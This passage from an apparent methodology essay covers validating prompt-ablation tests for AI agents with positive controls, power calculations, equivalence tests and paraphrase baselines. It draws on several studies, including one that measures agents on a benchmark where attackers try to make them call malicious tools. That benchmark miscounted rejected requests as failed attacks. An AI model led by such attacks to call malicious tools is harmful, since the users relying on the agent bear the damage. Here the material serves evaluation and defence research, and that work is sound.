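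The scorer is a likely cause of the missed detection. Many tasks in this benchmark pass if the airline's records end up in the right state. For some requests that is the starting state, so an agent that hands over to a human without doing anything passes. Yadav found support for this explanation in a second, automatically generated suite. There, checks of the final state recorded a drop of 7 points under the inverted rule, whereas a language model that judged the transcripts recorded a drop of 22. The small number of runs may also have contributed. Yadav ran each task once per version, and the intervals for the hand-written suite extended about 15 points either side of the estimate.

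Another of the defects shows why a team should count the scenarios that call for the rule. Yadav removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations. All three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and had previously passed now failed, but the suite's total rose from 25 passes to 27 because results on unrelated tasks happened to improve. (Reruns suggested that two of the three original passes had themselves been lucky.) Yadav gives a simple limit for such cases. If *b* scenarios involve the edited element and pass under the original prompt, then in a suite of *N* scenarios the edit can directly lower the pass rate by at most

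$$\frac{b}{N}$$

Here the edit could affect only 3 of the 50 cases, so it could change the result by at most 6 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. Testers can calculate this limit before they run the control. If only three of the support team's 50 scenarios concerned refunds, the team should analyse those three separately or write more refund scenarios.

The control manipulation can also fail to have its intended effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of interpretability methods for language models, used a positive control that should have damaged a model's predictions of one concept more than its other predictions. The researchers tried it at two layers in each of two small models. At one layer, it did the opposite in 93% of cases, and the test being evaluated detected the intended effect only 7% of the time. That 7% is not good evidence that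 the test is insensitive, because the control had not produced the effect the test was supposed to detect.

The researchers relied on the control only at the two layers where the damage moved the score in the wrong direction in fewer than 10% of cases. The test detected the damage 79% and 100% of the time at those layers. The researchers acknowledge that these rates depend on that choice of layers, because they used the same score to decide whether the control was valid and whether the test had detected the damage. Prompt testers can avoid this problem by reading the replies to check, independently of the scorer, whether the agent obeyed the contrary rule.

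### How much a passed control should change a belief

Bayes' rule can show how much the control adds. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule matters. If the test works, it has 90% power, meaning that it detects a rule that matters 90% of the time, and it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the rule doesn't matter. If the test doesn't work, it reports a change 5% of the time whatever the truth. Let *w* be the probability that the test works. The probability of an unchanged result when the rule matters is then

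$$u = 0.10\,w + 0.95\,(1 - w)$$

When the rule doesn't matter, the probability is 0.95 whether or not the test works. Because the team started at even odds, its belief after an unchanged result should be

$$P(\text{rule matters} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \frac{u}{u + 0.95}$$

If the team is 60% confident in its test, *u* is 0.44, and the probability that the rule matters falls from 50% to about 32%. Few people would delete an important rule on that evidence. If the team is 97% confident, *u* is about 0.13 and the probability falls to about 12%. Complete certainty that the test works would lower it only to about 10%, because a test with 90% power still misses one real effect in ten.

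A passed control can account for the rise from 60% to 97%. Suppose a working test registers the contrary rule 99% of the time, while a test that doesn't work appears to register it 5% of the time. The probability that the test works, given that the control passed, is then

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.99}{0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0.05} \approx 0.97$$

Under the same assumptions, a failed control lowers the probability that the test works to about 2%. An ablation that shows no change then leaves the team's belief about the rule at almost exactly 50%, where it started. Even if a working test would fail the control 10% of the time because the model ignored the contrary rule, the belief would fall only to about 47%.

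The benefit depends heavily on how much the team already trusted its test. A team that was 95% confident would go from 50% to about 13% without the control and to about 10% with it, a difference that may not justify the extra runs. The starting figure of 60% is an assumption, but results from Kahani and Bagherzadeh and from Yadav suggest that it isn't too pessimistic. In Yadav's airline experiments, the hand-written suite caught none of the seven defects and the generated suite caught one.

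The calculation also assumes that a working test can detect an effect of the size that deletion would cause. In the refund example, 40 runs per version give 90% power only if deletion lowers the success rate by roughly 26 points, from 95% to 69%. The 85-point response to the contrary rule doesn't establish that the test could detect a much smaller loss, so a team that cares about small losses needs weaker controls as well. The response also doesn't rule out a fault that affects only the deletion, such as a text replacement that silently fails. The 5% chance that a faulty test passes the control must include all such cases.

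### Known positives in published studies

No published prompt ablation appears to have used a reversed rule as the positive control for a deletion. Yadav inverted one rule and deleted another in the same agent, but used both changes as defects for grading test suites. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of tool-using agents across languages, comes close in design. Besides a baseline, it had one condition that removed translation and another that required it. The study used both conditions to test predictions about the effect of translation, rather than using the second to validate a null result from the first.

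They checked whether the models obeyed the mandate. One model, Sarvam-M, complied in its first action 81.4% of the time, compared with 98.7% to 99.6% for the others. The researchers therefore warn that the small effect they found in Sarvam-M may partly reflect a weak manipulation. A team using a contrary instruction should report its own model's first-action compliance rate.

Two other studies from 2026 used known positives to help interpret negative results, though both altered models' internal workings rather than their prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone has tampered with their computation. In some trials, Ferrara changed the numbers passing through one layer of a model, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without changing anything.

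None of the eight models did better than chance. Ferrara measured their performance by the probability that a trial with tampering gets a higher "something changed" score than a sham trial, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the result was about 0.5007. A small pilot had also found nothing, but Ferrara declined to interpret it because either the models could have been unable to report the change or the instrument could have been unable to register a report.

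For the main study, Ferrara trained a copy of one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report this kind of tampering. Ferrara trained the copy on 400 different alterations and tested it on 100 new ones. It reported a change in all 100 trials with tampering and no change in each of the 100 sham trials. Even with no errors in 100 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. But the result is convincing evidence that the questions and scoring could have registered a correct report.

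Ferrara also had to show that the untrained models contained information about the alterations. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of two of them could tell altered trials from sham ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the information was present in those two models even though their answers didn't reflect it.

The trained copy is less informative about some of the other models, because it gave a readable answer in every trial and they did not. The smallest of the eight models almost never gave an answer that the scoring program could read, and another lost two thirds of its trials with tampering because its reasoning exceeded the length limit. Ferrara reports these problems and limits the conclusions about both models accordingly. In a prompt ablation, the contrary rule and the deletion both run on the same model, so the control would reveal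 whether the scoring program can't read that model's answers.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used positive controls to find out whether anything could pass their very strict test. They studied activation steering, in which researchers add a vector, or set of numbers, to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in some direction. Such a vector might make a model less inclined to flatter the user, but so might a random disturbance of similar strength. Luo and colleagues therefore compared each vector with three families of alternatives. To pass, a vector had to beat all three on both its average effect and its effect on the items where it worked worst.

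A vector meant to reduce flattery in the model Qwen3-14B failed an audit by Luo and colleagues. The failure could mean that the vector's effect was not specific to flattery, or that the audit's requirements were too strict for any vector to meet. The researchers then tested vectors meant to make a model continue English text in French, an effect that should be strong and easy to recognise. These vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paper describes these controls before the original audit, although they were run afterwards, because "a negative audit is uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable".

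The passes are more fragile than Ferrara's perfect score, because none held when Luo and colleagues allowed for a small departure from the assumptions behind their statistical test. They also never measured how often the worst-case requirement would detect a real effect, so they say the flattery vector's result fails to establish specificity rather than counting it as evidence against specificity.

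The controls also differed from the audit they were meant to support. The researchers tested the French vectors on 512 items and the flattery vector on 128. In Qwen3-14B, the French vectors acted on a different layer, and the researchers built one of the three families of alternatives differently. The controls show that a vector can pass with 512 items, but they leave some doubt about whether any vector had a realistic chance of passing the original audit with 128. A team running a prompt ablation can avoid this doubt by using the same scenarios and number of runs for the contrary rule as for the deletion.

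## The objection that a strong control shows too little

Some researchers object that a test can detect a huge change and still have almost no chance of detecting a small one. The effects of the contrary rule and the deletion can differ greatly in size, even when both run on the same scenarios the same number of times. In the refund example, reversing the rule lowered correct routing by 85 percentage points, but the team may be worried about a loss of 5 points.

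Suppose the team had run only five refund requests under each version of the prompt and compared the counts with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If the agent sends 95% of refunds to billing under the original rule and 10% under the contrary rule, the team would detect the reversal about 83% of the time. If deleting the rule lowered the rate from 95% to 90%, the team would detect the drop less than 0.1% of the time. The control would usually pass, but the team could not rule out a 5-point loss if deleting the rule produced no detectable change.

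Scorers can have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tested three language models as judges of paired answers to tasks with five requirements. When one answer met all five requirements and the other met none, all three judges always chose the better answer. When the better answer met just one more requirement than the other, Qwen-14B still always chose it, Qwen-32B chose it 94% of the time, and Llama-8B chose it 61% of the time. A test that used only the widest gap would not have revealed Llama-8B's errors on closer pairs.

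Drug regulators ask for positive controls with weaker effects. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) deals with drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. Developers of a new automatic method for measuring the interval must show that it can detect the effects of drugs "near the threshold of regulatory concern". Dedicated QT trials aim to exclude an effect of more than 10 milliseconds, so a drug that lengthened the interval by 100 milliseconds would be a poor check of the method.

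### Planting effects of known size

One remedy is to plant effects of several sizes and see which ones the test detects. Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *SignalAudit-QD*, did this in a study of whether data on AI patents help predict how often Americans search Google for 20 AI-related terms. They fitted the same forecasting model with and without the patent data, so the study ablated an input rather than a prompt. Google reports search interest on a scale from 0 to 100, and the forecasts missed by about 3.15 points on average. Adding the patent data changed that error by +0.0012 points, with a 95% interval from −0.0363 to +0.0387.

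To find out how large an effect this unchanged result could have missed, the researchers altered the search data so that patents did predict them. They calculated a monthly measure of growth in patent publications, added a multiple of it to the following month's search interest for every term, and fitted both models again. When they added 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point of search interest per standard deviation of the patent measure, the interval for the change in error still included zero. When they added 2 points, the patent data lowered the error by 0.0728 points, with an interval from −0.1307 to −0.0189.

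Rafe and colleagues conclude that their study could recover a strong signal but was not sensitive enough to validate small effects. They write that this calibration replaces "the unsupported inference that an arbitrarily destructive transform proves sensitivity". They had reason to distrust such transforms. In an earlier version of the study, they shifted the patent data by 24 months, wrapping the end of the series round to the beginning, and the forecasts appeared to get worse. The apparent harm disappeared when they fixed the wrap-around.

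However, they planted each effect only once. The results suggest that detection begins between 1 and 2 points, but don't show how often the study would detect an effect of either size.

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, planted effects repeatedly and counted how many were detected. They used Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 cases in which an attacker tries to make an AI agent call a malicious tool. For one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13.6% of results differed between two random orders of the benchmark's tool list. With that much variation, the effect of a defence that stopped a few attacks could easily go undetected.

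Bounite and Iklassov took twelve recorded runs of the whole benchmark, split them at random into two groups of six, and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group, as if a defence had stopped them. They repeated this 2,000 times. With all six runs in each group, their test detected a 3-point fall in the attack success rate every time and a 2-point fall 74.5% of the time. A standard test on one run from each group detected these falls only 29.5% and 12.8% of the time. The researchers warn that all the figures come from one pool of twelve runs and only illustrate the difference. Either design would probably have detected a drastic edit to the agent's prompt, so using such an edit as a positive control would not have shown which design could detect a 3-point change.

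### Grading a contrary instruction

The support team can weaken its control by using the contrary rule in only some runs. With 400 runs, for example, it could use the contrary rule in 40 and the original rule in the other 360. Since reversing the rule in every run lowers correct routing by 85 points, reversing it in a tenth of the runs should lower the average by 8.5 points.

| Share of runs with the contrary rule | Expected fall in correct routing | Chance of detection with 40 runs per version | Chance of detection with 400 runs per version |
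|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 points | 11% | 65% |
| 10% | 8.5 points | 26% | 99% |
| 25% | 21.25 points | 78% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 85 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These chances come from the normal approximation explained below and assume that every run is independent. The full reversal is an undemanding test because both designs detect it equally well, while only the larger one has a reasonable chance of detecting a fall of 4 or 8 points.

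To test each strength without a new set of runs, the team can draw records at random from its existing runs under the original and contrary rules, mix them in the right proportion, and repeat the draw a thousand times to see how often its analysis detects the difference. It also needs a separate batch of runs under the original rule to compare with the mixture, because otherwise some records would appear on both sides of the comparison.

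Another way to grade the control is to narrow the rule. "Send refund requests for returned goods to the general queue" would affect only the scenarios with a return. If one scenario in ten involves a return, correct routing should again fall by about 8.5 points. In this version every run contains the edited prompt, so the control also shows whether the agent can apply the new rule selectively.

Mixing records produces a small average change out of a few blatant ones, so it is a good test of the number of runs and the statistical analysis, but not of whether the scorer can detect a subtle change in a single reply. Llama-8B would have passed such a test as a judge, because it detected every wide gap.

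The limitation hardly matters for routing, which is easy to score. In a test of politeness, the team should weaken the contrary instruction, perhaps by telling the agent to leave out apologies rather than to be rude. The team won't know in advance how large the effect will be, so someone has to read a sample of replies to confirm that the agent's behaviour changed.

### Calculating the minimum detectable effect

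The other common remedy is to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the experiment would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Let *p*₁ be the success rate under the original prompt, *p*₂ the rate after the edit, and *n* the number of independent runs under each version. The minimum detectable fall, δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂, is approximately

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{n}}$$

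The square root is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the team repeated the experiment. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because *p*₂ depends on δ, the team has to try values of δ until the two sides of the equation are equal, or use software. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes a calculation based on the same kind of approximation.

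In the refund example, *p*₁ is 0.95 and *n* is 40. Suppose the team tries a fall of 22 points, so that *p*₂ is 0.73. The expression under the square root is (0.0475 + 0.1971) / 40, the standard error is about 0.078, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.219. So with 40 runs per version, the team can reliably detect a fall of about 22 points. The same calculation for larger experiments gives the following figures.

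| Independent runs per version | Smallest fall from 95% detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 40 | 22 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

A team with 40 runs would miss a true loss of 15 points almost half the time, no matter how strongly the agent responded to the contrary rule. The approximation behind this estimate is rough with so few runs and a rate so close to 100%, so a simulation is safer for small experiments.

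The minimum detectable effect is, by convention, the true effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. Smaller effects can still be detected, but they become steadily harder to detect as they shrink. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how to phrase feedback for coding models, found a wording effect of 27.6 points for one model. The minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 34.9 points, so the paper concludes that an effect of 27.6 could be neither shown nor ruled out. As a general rule, that is a little too strict. By the usual approximation, such an experiment would detect a true effect of that size about 60% of the time, though the paper's correction for multiple comparisons would reduce this chance.

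### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The formula assumes independent runs, but four runs of each of ten scenarios are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a customer in one run will probably do so again when the scenario is repeated, so the team learns less from a second run of a scenario than from a first run of a new one.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives the standard correction from survey research, called the design effect:

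$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

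Even a low correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when *m* is high. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence language models that act as judges, had 8,387 results from only 63 test items, or about 133 per item. The correlation was just 0.066, but *AMEL* calculates that its results were equivalent to only about 870 independent ones.

Suppose the correlation in the refund experiment is 0.1 and the team can do 400 runs per version. If it runs each of its ten scenarios 40 times, the design effect is 4.9, the runs are equivalent to about 82 independent ones, and the minimum detectable fall is about 14 points. If it writes 100 scenarios and runs each four times, the 400 runs are equivalent to about 308 independent ones, and the minimum detectable fall is about 6 points. With only ten scenarios, the team could not get the equivalent of more than 100 independent runs,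 however many times it ran each scenario.

Repeats are still worth having when new scenarios are hard to write. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would reduce it to about 4.2%.

The design effect can overstate the uncertainty when both versions of the prompt run on the same scenarios. If a scenario is hard with and without the rule, its difficulty cancels out when the team compares the versions scenario by scenario. But an edit may affect some scenarios more than others, and that variation remains. The simplest safe method is to calculate one difference per scenario and treat those differences as the data.

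With only ten differences, standard formulas for power can still be misleading. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which reports an experiment with teams of agents, avoids them because they would have substantially overstated the power of a test with 12 clusters of related results. It instead simulates the experiment 1,000 times for each possible effect size and counts how often the test detects the effect.

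### Null results that passed their controls

Zhang and Yao (2026) found in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* that a study can pass its positive controls and still have far too little data. They studied how well models of people's emotional responses to sound carry over to new settings. In one analysis, they tested whether each of 31 listeners' brain activity could predict that listener's ratings of short pieces of music.

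As a positive control, they tried to predict from the same recordings how far into the session each piece was played. This should be possible for every listener, because the electrodes and the listener's alertness both drift over time. The control passed for 29 of the 31 listeners. But of the 248 tests on the ratings, 9 were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance.

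Zhang and Yao then removed the effects of eye movements from the recordings. This raised the number of listeners who passed the control from 26 to 29, but the number of significant results for the ratings fell from 13 to 9. They still found no effect with the more sensitive measurement, which looks like strong evidence that there was none.

A simulation showed that the analysis would detect a correlation of 0.40 only 10 to 13% of the time (the paper gives both figures), because each listener had rated only about 30 pieces. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 ratings per listener. Zhang and Yao therefore conclude only that no very large association is obvious in individual listeners. They write that a null result can still be uninformative even with positive controls.

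They also checked a calculation of this kind against a real effect. In recordings of another 75 listeners, the brain's response to a simple tone was unmistakable in the group average. With about 240 tones per person, the researchers detected the response in 72 of the 75 listeners, but with 30 tones, in only 53%. Their predictions of such detection rates, made from a separate half of each person's data, were off by 3 percentage points on average. A prompt tester could likewise analyze smaller and smaller random samples of runs from a graded control to see when detection becomes unreliable.

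Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, report the limits of their null results more directly. Their monitor warns an agent when a tool returns suspicious data and lists other tools to use instead. To find out which part of the warning mattered, they removed the list and gave the same 57 tasks to two models, for 114 comparisons.

Agents completed 29 of the 114 tasks with no warning, 30 with a warning but no list, and 43 with the full warning. Restoring the list therefore raised completion by 11.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.028), whereas the warning without the list raised it by only 0.9 points. The latter comparison and five others found no effect, but their minimum detectable effects ranged from 17 to 23 points, so Panthi and Abdelfattah say that readers can't treat these null results as evidence of equivalence.

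The detected effect of 11.4 points is smaller than any of those figures. An experiment can detect effects below its minimum, but less reliably, and those that reach significance tend to look larger than they are.

### Equivalence testing

A team that wants to delete a rule needs to show that any loss is too small to matter. An equivalence test suits this purpose because its null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test isn't designed for this, since its null hypothesis is that there is no difference.

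*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the usual method. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. (This δ is a choice about what matters, whereas the earlier δ depended on the size of the experiment.) If Δ is the true difference, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

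The method uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss of at least δ and one against a gain of at least δ. To claim equivalence at the 5% level, the researcher must reject both possibilities, which happens if and only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

In the refund example, correct routing fell from 38 of 40 to 37 of 40 when the team deleted the rule. The 90% interval for the change, again by Newcombe's method, runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 8. This result would establish equivalence within 15 points, but not within 10 or 5. If the true rates were both 95%, the team would need about 325 independent runs per version for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. A team concerned only about losses could ignore the upper end of the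 interval and would need about 235 runs per version.

How much a pass shows depends largely on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models scoring near the top of its scale, because these models were 30 to 48 points away from the next group. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points to show how much the conclusion depended on the choice. For the refund rule, it would be better to base the margin on the cost of a misrouted refund.

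A researcher who sees the data first can always find a margin wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when a model that grades answers is replaced by a newer version, calculated its margins from the data but describes them only as exclusion bounds. They rule out effects at least as large as the margin without establishing equivalence. For one replication with 33 observations, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations on either side of zero. The paper calls that result inconclusive because a smaller effect could still matter.

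Fixing a margin doesn't guarantee a conclusive result either. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a 10-point margin to compare success rates on 40 tasks. Its two estimates of the difference, −10.00 and −9.58 points, were at or almost at the edge of that margin. The equivalence tests gave *p* = 0.500 and *p* = 0.471, so the study had no grounds for claiming equivalence. Its archived materials contain no outside reason for choosing 10 points.

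After an experiment, the confidence interval is usually more informative than the minimum detectable effect. Panthi and Abdelfattah's 95% interval for the warning without a list ran from −6.14 to +7.89 points. By the same approximation as before, that width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points, well below the 18 they calculated by simulation. Their simulation may have assumed more variation than the data contained. If they had fixed a margin of 10 points beforehand, the result would have passed an equivalence test, although 10 points is a wide margin when agents complete only about a quarter of the tasks.

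Much larger experiments can support much stronger claims. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five models to test whether encouraging or threatening prompts affect the accuracy of their answers. The difference between positive and negative wording was 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Earlier research on comparable tasks had reported effects of 2 to 5 points. The intraclass correlation for test items was 0.51, so the researchers compared the wordings on the same items to remove differences in difficulty. This null result is far more informative than one from 40 runs, provided that the models received the intended wordings and the scoring worked.

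### What these calculations take for granted

People who defend strong controls base their reply on that condition. A power calculation uses the recorded success rate and the number of runs. It assumes that the edit reached the model and that the scorer recorded what the model did, so it can't reveal a failure in either step.

Bounite and Iklassov found an extreme example. The software for Agent Security Bench begins each request with two system messages, which two of their models did not accept. In four runs, two with each model, the server rejected all 400 requests, so no attack reached either model. The benchmark recorded every rejected request as a failed attack and reported an attack success rate of 0%, the same rate it would report for a model that resisted every attack.

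Suppose both versions of a prompt had failed in this way. Each would score 0 out of 400, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +1 point. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The formula for the minimum detectable effect would give a rise of about 2 points, although the experiment could not detect any change. A broken test can produce very consistent records, which make the estimate look precise in these calculations. An edit that should have made the attacks succeed would have exposed the fault.

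More data can't repair such faults. Zhang and Yao also had skin-conductance recordings from 94 people, whose responses should have weakened as they got used to the sounds. Only 35% of them showed this change, and nobody passed both positive controls. The researchers withdrew this part of the study instead of reporting a null result. A larger sample would also not have fixed the faulty matching of programs in Panossian's study, which affected both the positive result and the null one.

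In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a score to judge whether a pattern of activity inside a language model belonged to the model's representation of moral content. At one position in the text, patterns known to belong scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but random patterns could score as high as 0.557, so a low score there was no evidence that a pattern did not belong. The model's activity at that position varied in too few independent ways for the score to be useful. The positive control revealed this problem, which a sample-size calculation would have missed. Reblitz-Richardson recommends both calibrating against positive controls and calculating power before running an experiment.

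A strong control can miss partial failures. In another of Bounite and Iklassov's experiments, a defence against attacks caused the software to reject between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests to Mistral-Nemo-12B. The benchmark again counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. A drastic edit would still have clearly changed the results in those 320 cases, so the control would probably have passed. Testers therefore also need to count rejected requests separately.

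The calculation from the previous section shows how a control and a larger sample help in different ways. Suppose again that the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule matters, but that deleting a rule that matters now causes a 5-point drop, from 95% to 90%. If the test works, it has about a 13% chance of detecting that drop with 40 independent runs per version and a 77% chance with 400. As before, the team is 60% confident that the test works if it has no control, and 97% confident after the contrary rule has passed. The table gives the probability that the rule matters when deleting it leaves the result unchanged.

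| | 40 runs per version | 400 runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Without a control | 49% | 35% |
| After a passed control | 48% | 21% |

With 40 runs, the control makes almost no difference, because even a test that works would usually miss a 5-point loss. The objection is correct for small experiments and small effects. With 400 runs, the control lowers the probability from 35% to 21%, because the main remaining doubt is whether the test works at all. A handful of runs is enough to detect the effect of a reversed rule, so the team can try it first and fix any fault it reveals before doing the other several hundred runs.

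## The case for comparing with harmless edits

A strong positive control and a large sample help a team avoid missing an effect, but they don't stop it from crediting a change to the wrong cause. Language models can respond to almost any change of wording, so a shift in the records doesn't prove that the meaning of the edited text mattered. Some researchers therefore argue that the first control should be a negative one, such as a paraphrase.

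Suppose that deleting the refund rule lowers correct routing from 95% to 88%, over enough runs to rule out chance. The agent may have needed the rule, or it may react to any change in that line. If changing "Send refund requests" to "Route refund requests" also lowers the rate to 88%, the team can't attribute the drop to the loss of the instruction. A contrary instruction changes the line too, so the effect of the positive control could also come from the edit itself rather than from what the new instruction says.

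### How much harmless edits change

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation. To check the labels, the researchers had another model reword the system prompt three times, keeping every threshold and rule. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the new labels for whether a task was exposed agreed with the original ones 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. So 11 to 16% of the labels changed under instructions with the same meaning. Some might also have changed if the researchers had run the original prompt again.

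Other systems look steadier. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rephrasing the forecasting agent's policy on using tools changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points in three domains, up in two and down in one. The two results are compatible because, in average accuracy, an answer that becomes wrong offsets another that becomes right, whereas a count of changed labels includes both. This noise therefore affects a comparison of success rates less than a count of changed answers.

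The noise matters more when the effect under study is small. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared four designs for agents that stand in for human participants in experiments, then reworded one of the designs twice. For DeepSeek V3.2 in one experiment, scores differed by up to 24.4 points across the four designs and by up to 13.3 points across the three wordings of a single design. For Mistral Nemo in another experiment, the ranges were 3.2 and 2.4 points, so wording alone could account for most of the apparent difference between designs.

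Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this sensitivity to scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that rigid answer matching often marks correct answers wrong for using a synonym. Models may well be less sensitive to wording than older studies suggest. But a false alarm misleads a prompt tester just as much whether it comes from the scorer or the model. A placebo edit can reveal either kind because its outputs go through the same scorer.

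### A paraphrase as the baseline

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this kind of control. They examine counterfactual prompting, in which a researcher changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and measures how the output changes. Every such edit also changes the prompt's wording, so the researcher sees only the combined effect of the new detail and the new words.

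Their first example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, chosen so that the patient's gender should not affect the answer. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% (*p* = 0.272), so the result of the gender swap alone does not look like evidence of bias.

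Gender may still have an effect of its own. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gender swaps may have changed anywhere from about 2 points fewer answers than the paraphrases to 3 points more. In a 70-billion-parameter model, gender swaps changed 7.4% of answers and paraphrases 6.0%, a difference that did reach significance (*p* = 0.038). This suggests that gender has a specific effect in that model, but one much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

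A fair paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of answers to one question that changed rose from 6% to 14%. So they measure how many tokens the targeted edit changes in each prompt and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they normally use the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the target. In one patient's description, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly."

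They then compare the two edits prompt by prompt. Let *d* measure how far the model's output moves, *p* be the original prompt, *p*′ the prompt with the targeted edit and *p*″ the paraphrase. For prompt *i*, the excess movement is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A one-sided paired *t*-test checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. Pairing helps because the model's responses to some borderline prompts vary whatever the edit, and subtraction cancels much of that variation.

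The choice of *d* also matters. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes, but it misses any movement that doesn't reach the boundary between two answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes." The Jensen–Shannon divergence works on the probabilities themselves. For output distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

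$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where *k* runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02, a small value but one that a test can detect if it recurs across many prompts.

Yang and colleagues confirmed the advantage by simulation. They took real outputs from the Llama models, added disturbances of known size and counted how often each measure detected them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence often detected moderate disturbances, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than it raised false alarms. However, the method needs the model's next-token probabilities. Some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide these probabilities, and they mean little for long, open-ended answers.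 A team without them has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

### Effects that a paraphrase could explain

The MedPerturb paper, which presented a set of edited patient descriptions, reported that gender and writing style influence models' advice on treatment. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a paraphrase baseline. They used 100 descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language. Combining the questions and edits with two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

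Only five tests found a larger change than the matched paraphrase produced, all for colourful language in the smaller model. At the corrected threshold, about 0.5 false positives would be expected by chance in 120 tests, so the effect is probably not due to chance alone. Part of it may still come from the amount of rewriting. Adding colourful language often changed more than half of a description, and for edits that changed over 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases matched the size of the edit within the tolerance, while the rest changed too little.

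Rerunning the original prompt measures only the randomness of the model's answers. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than that randomness. In 12 of those 14, however, it changed them no more than a paraphrase did on any measure. The paraphrase test was stricter and used different statistics, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 14 to 2 is due to wording. A team that only reruns its original prompt still risks mistaking a response to wording for a response to content.

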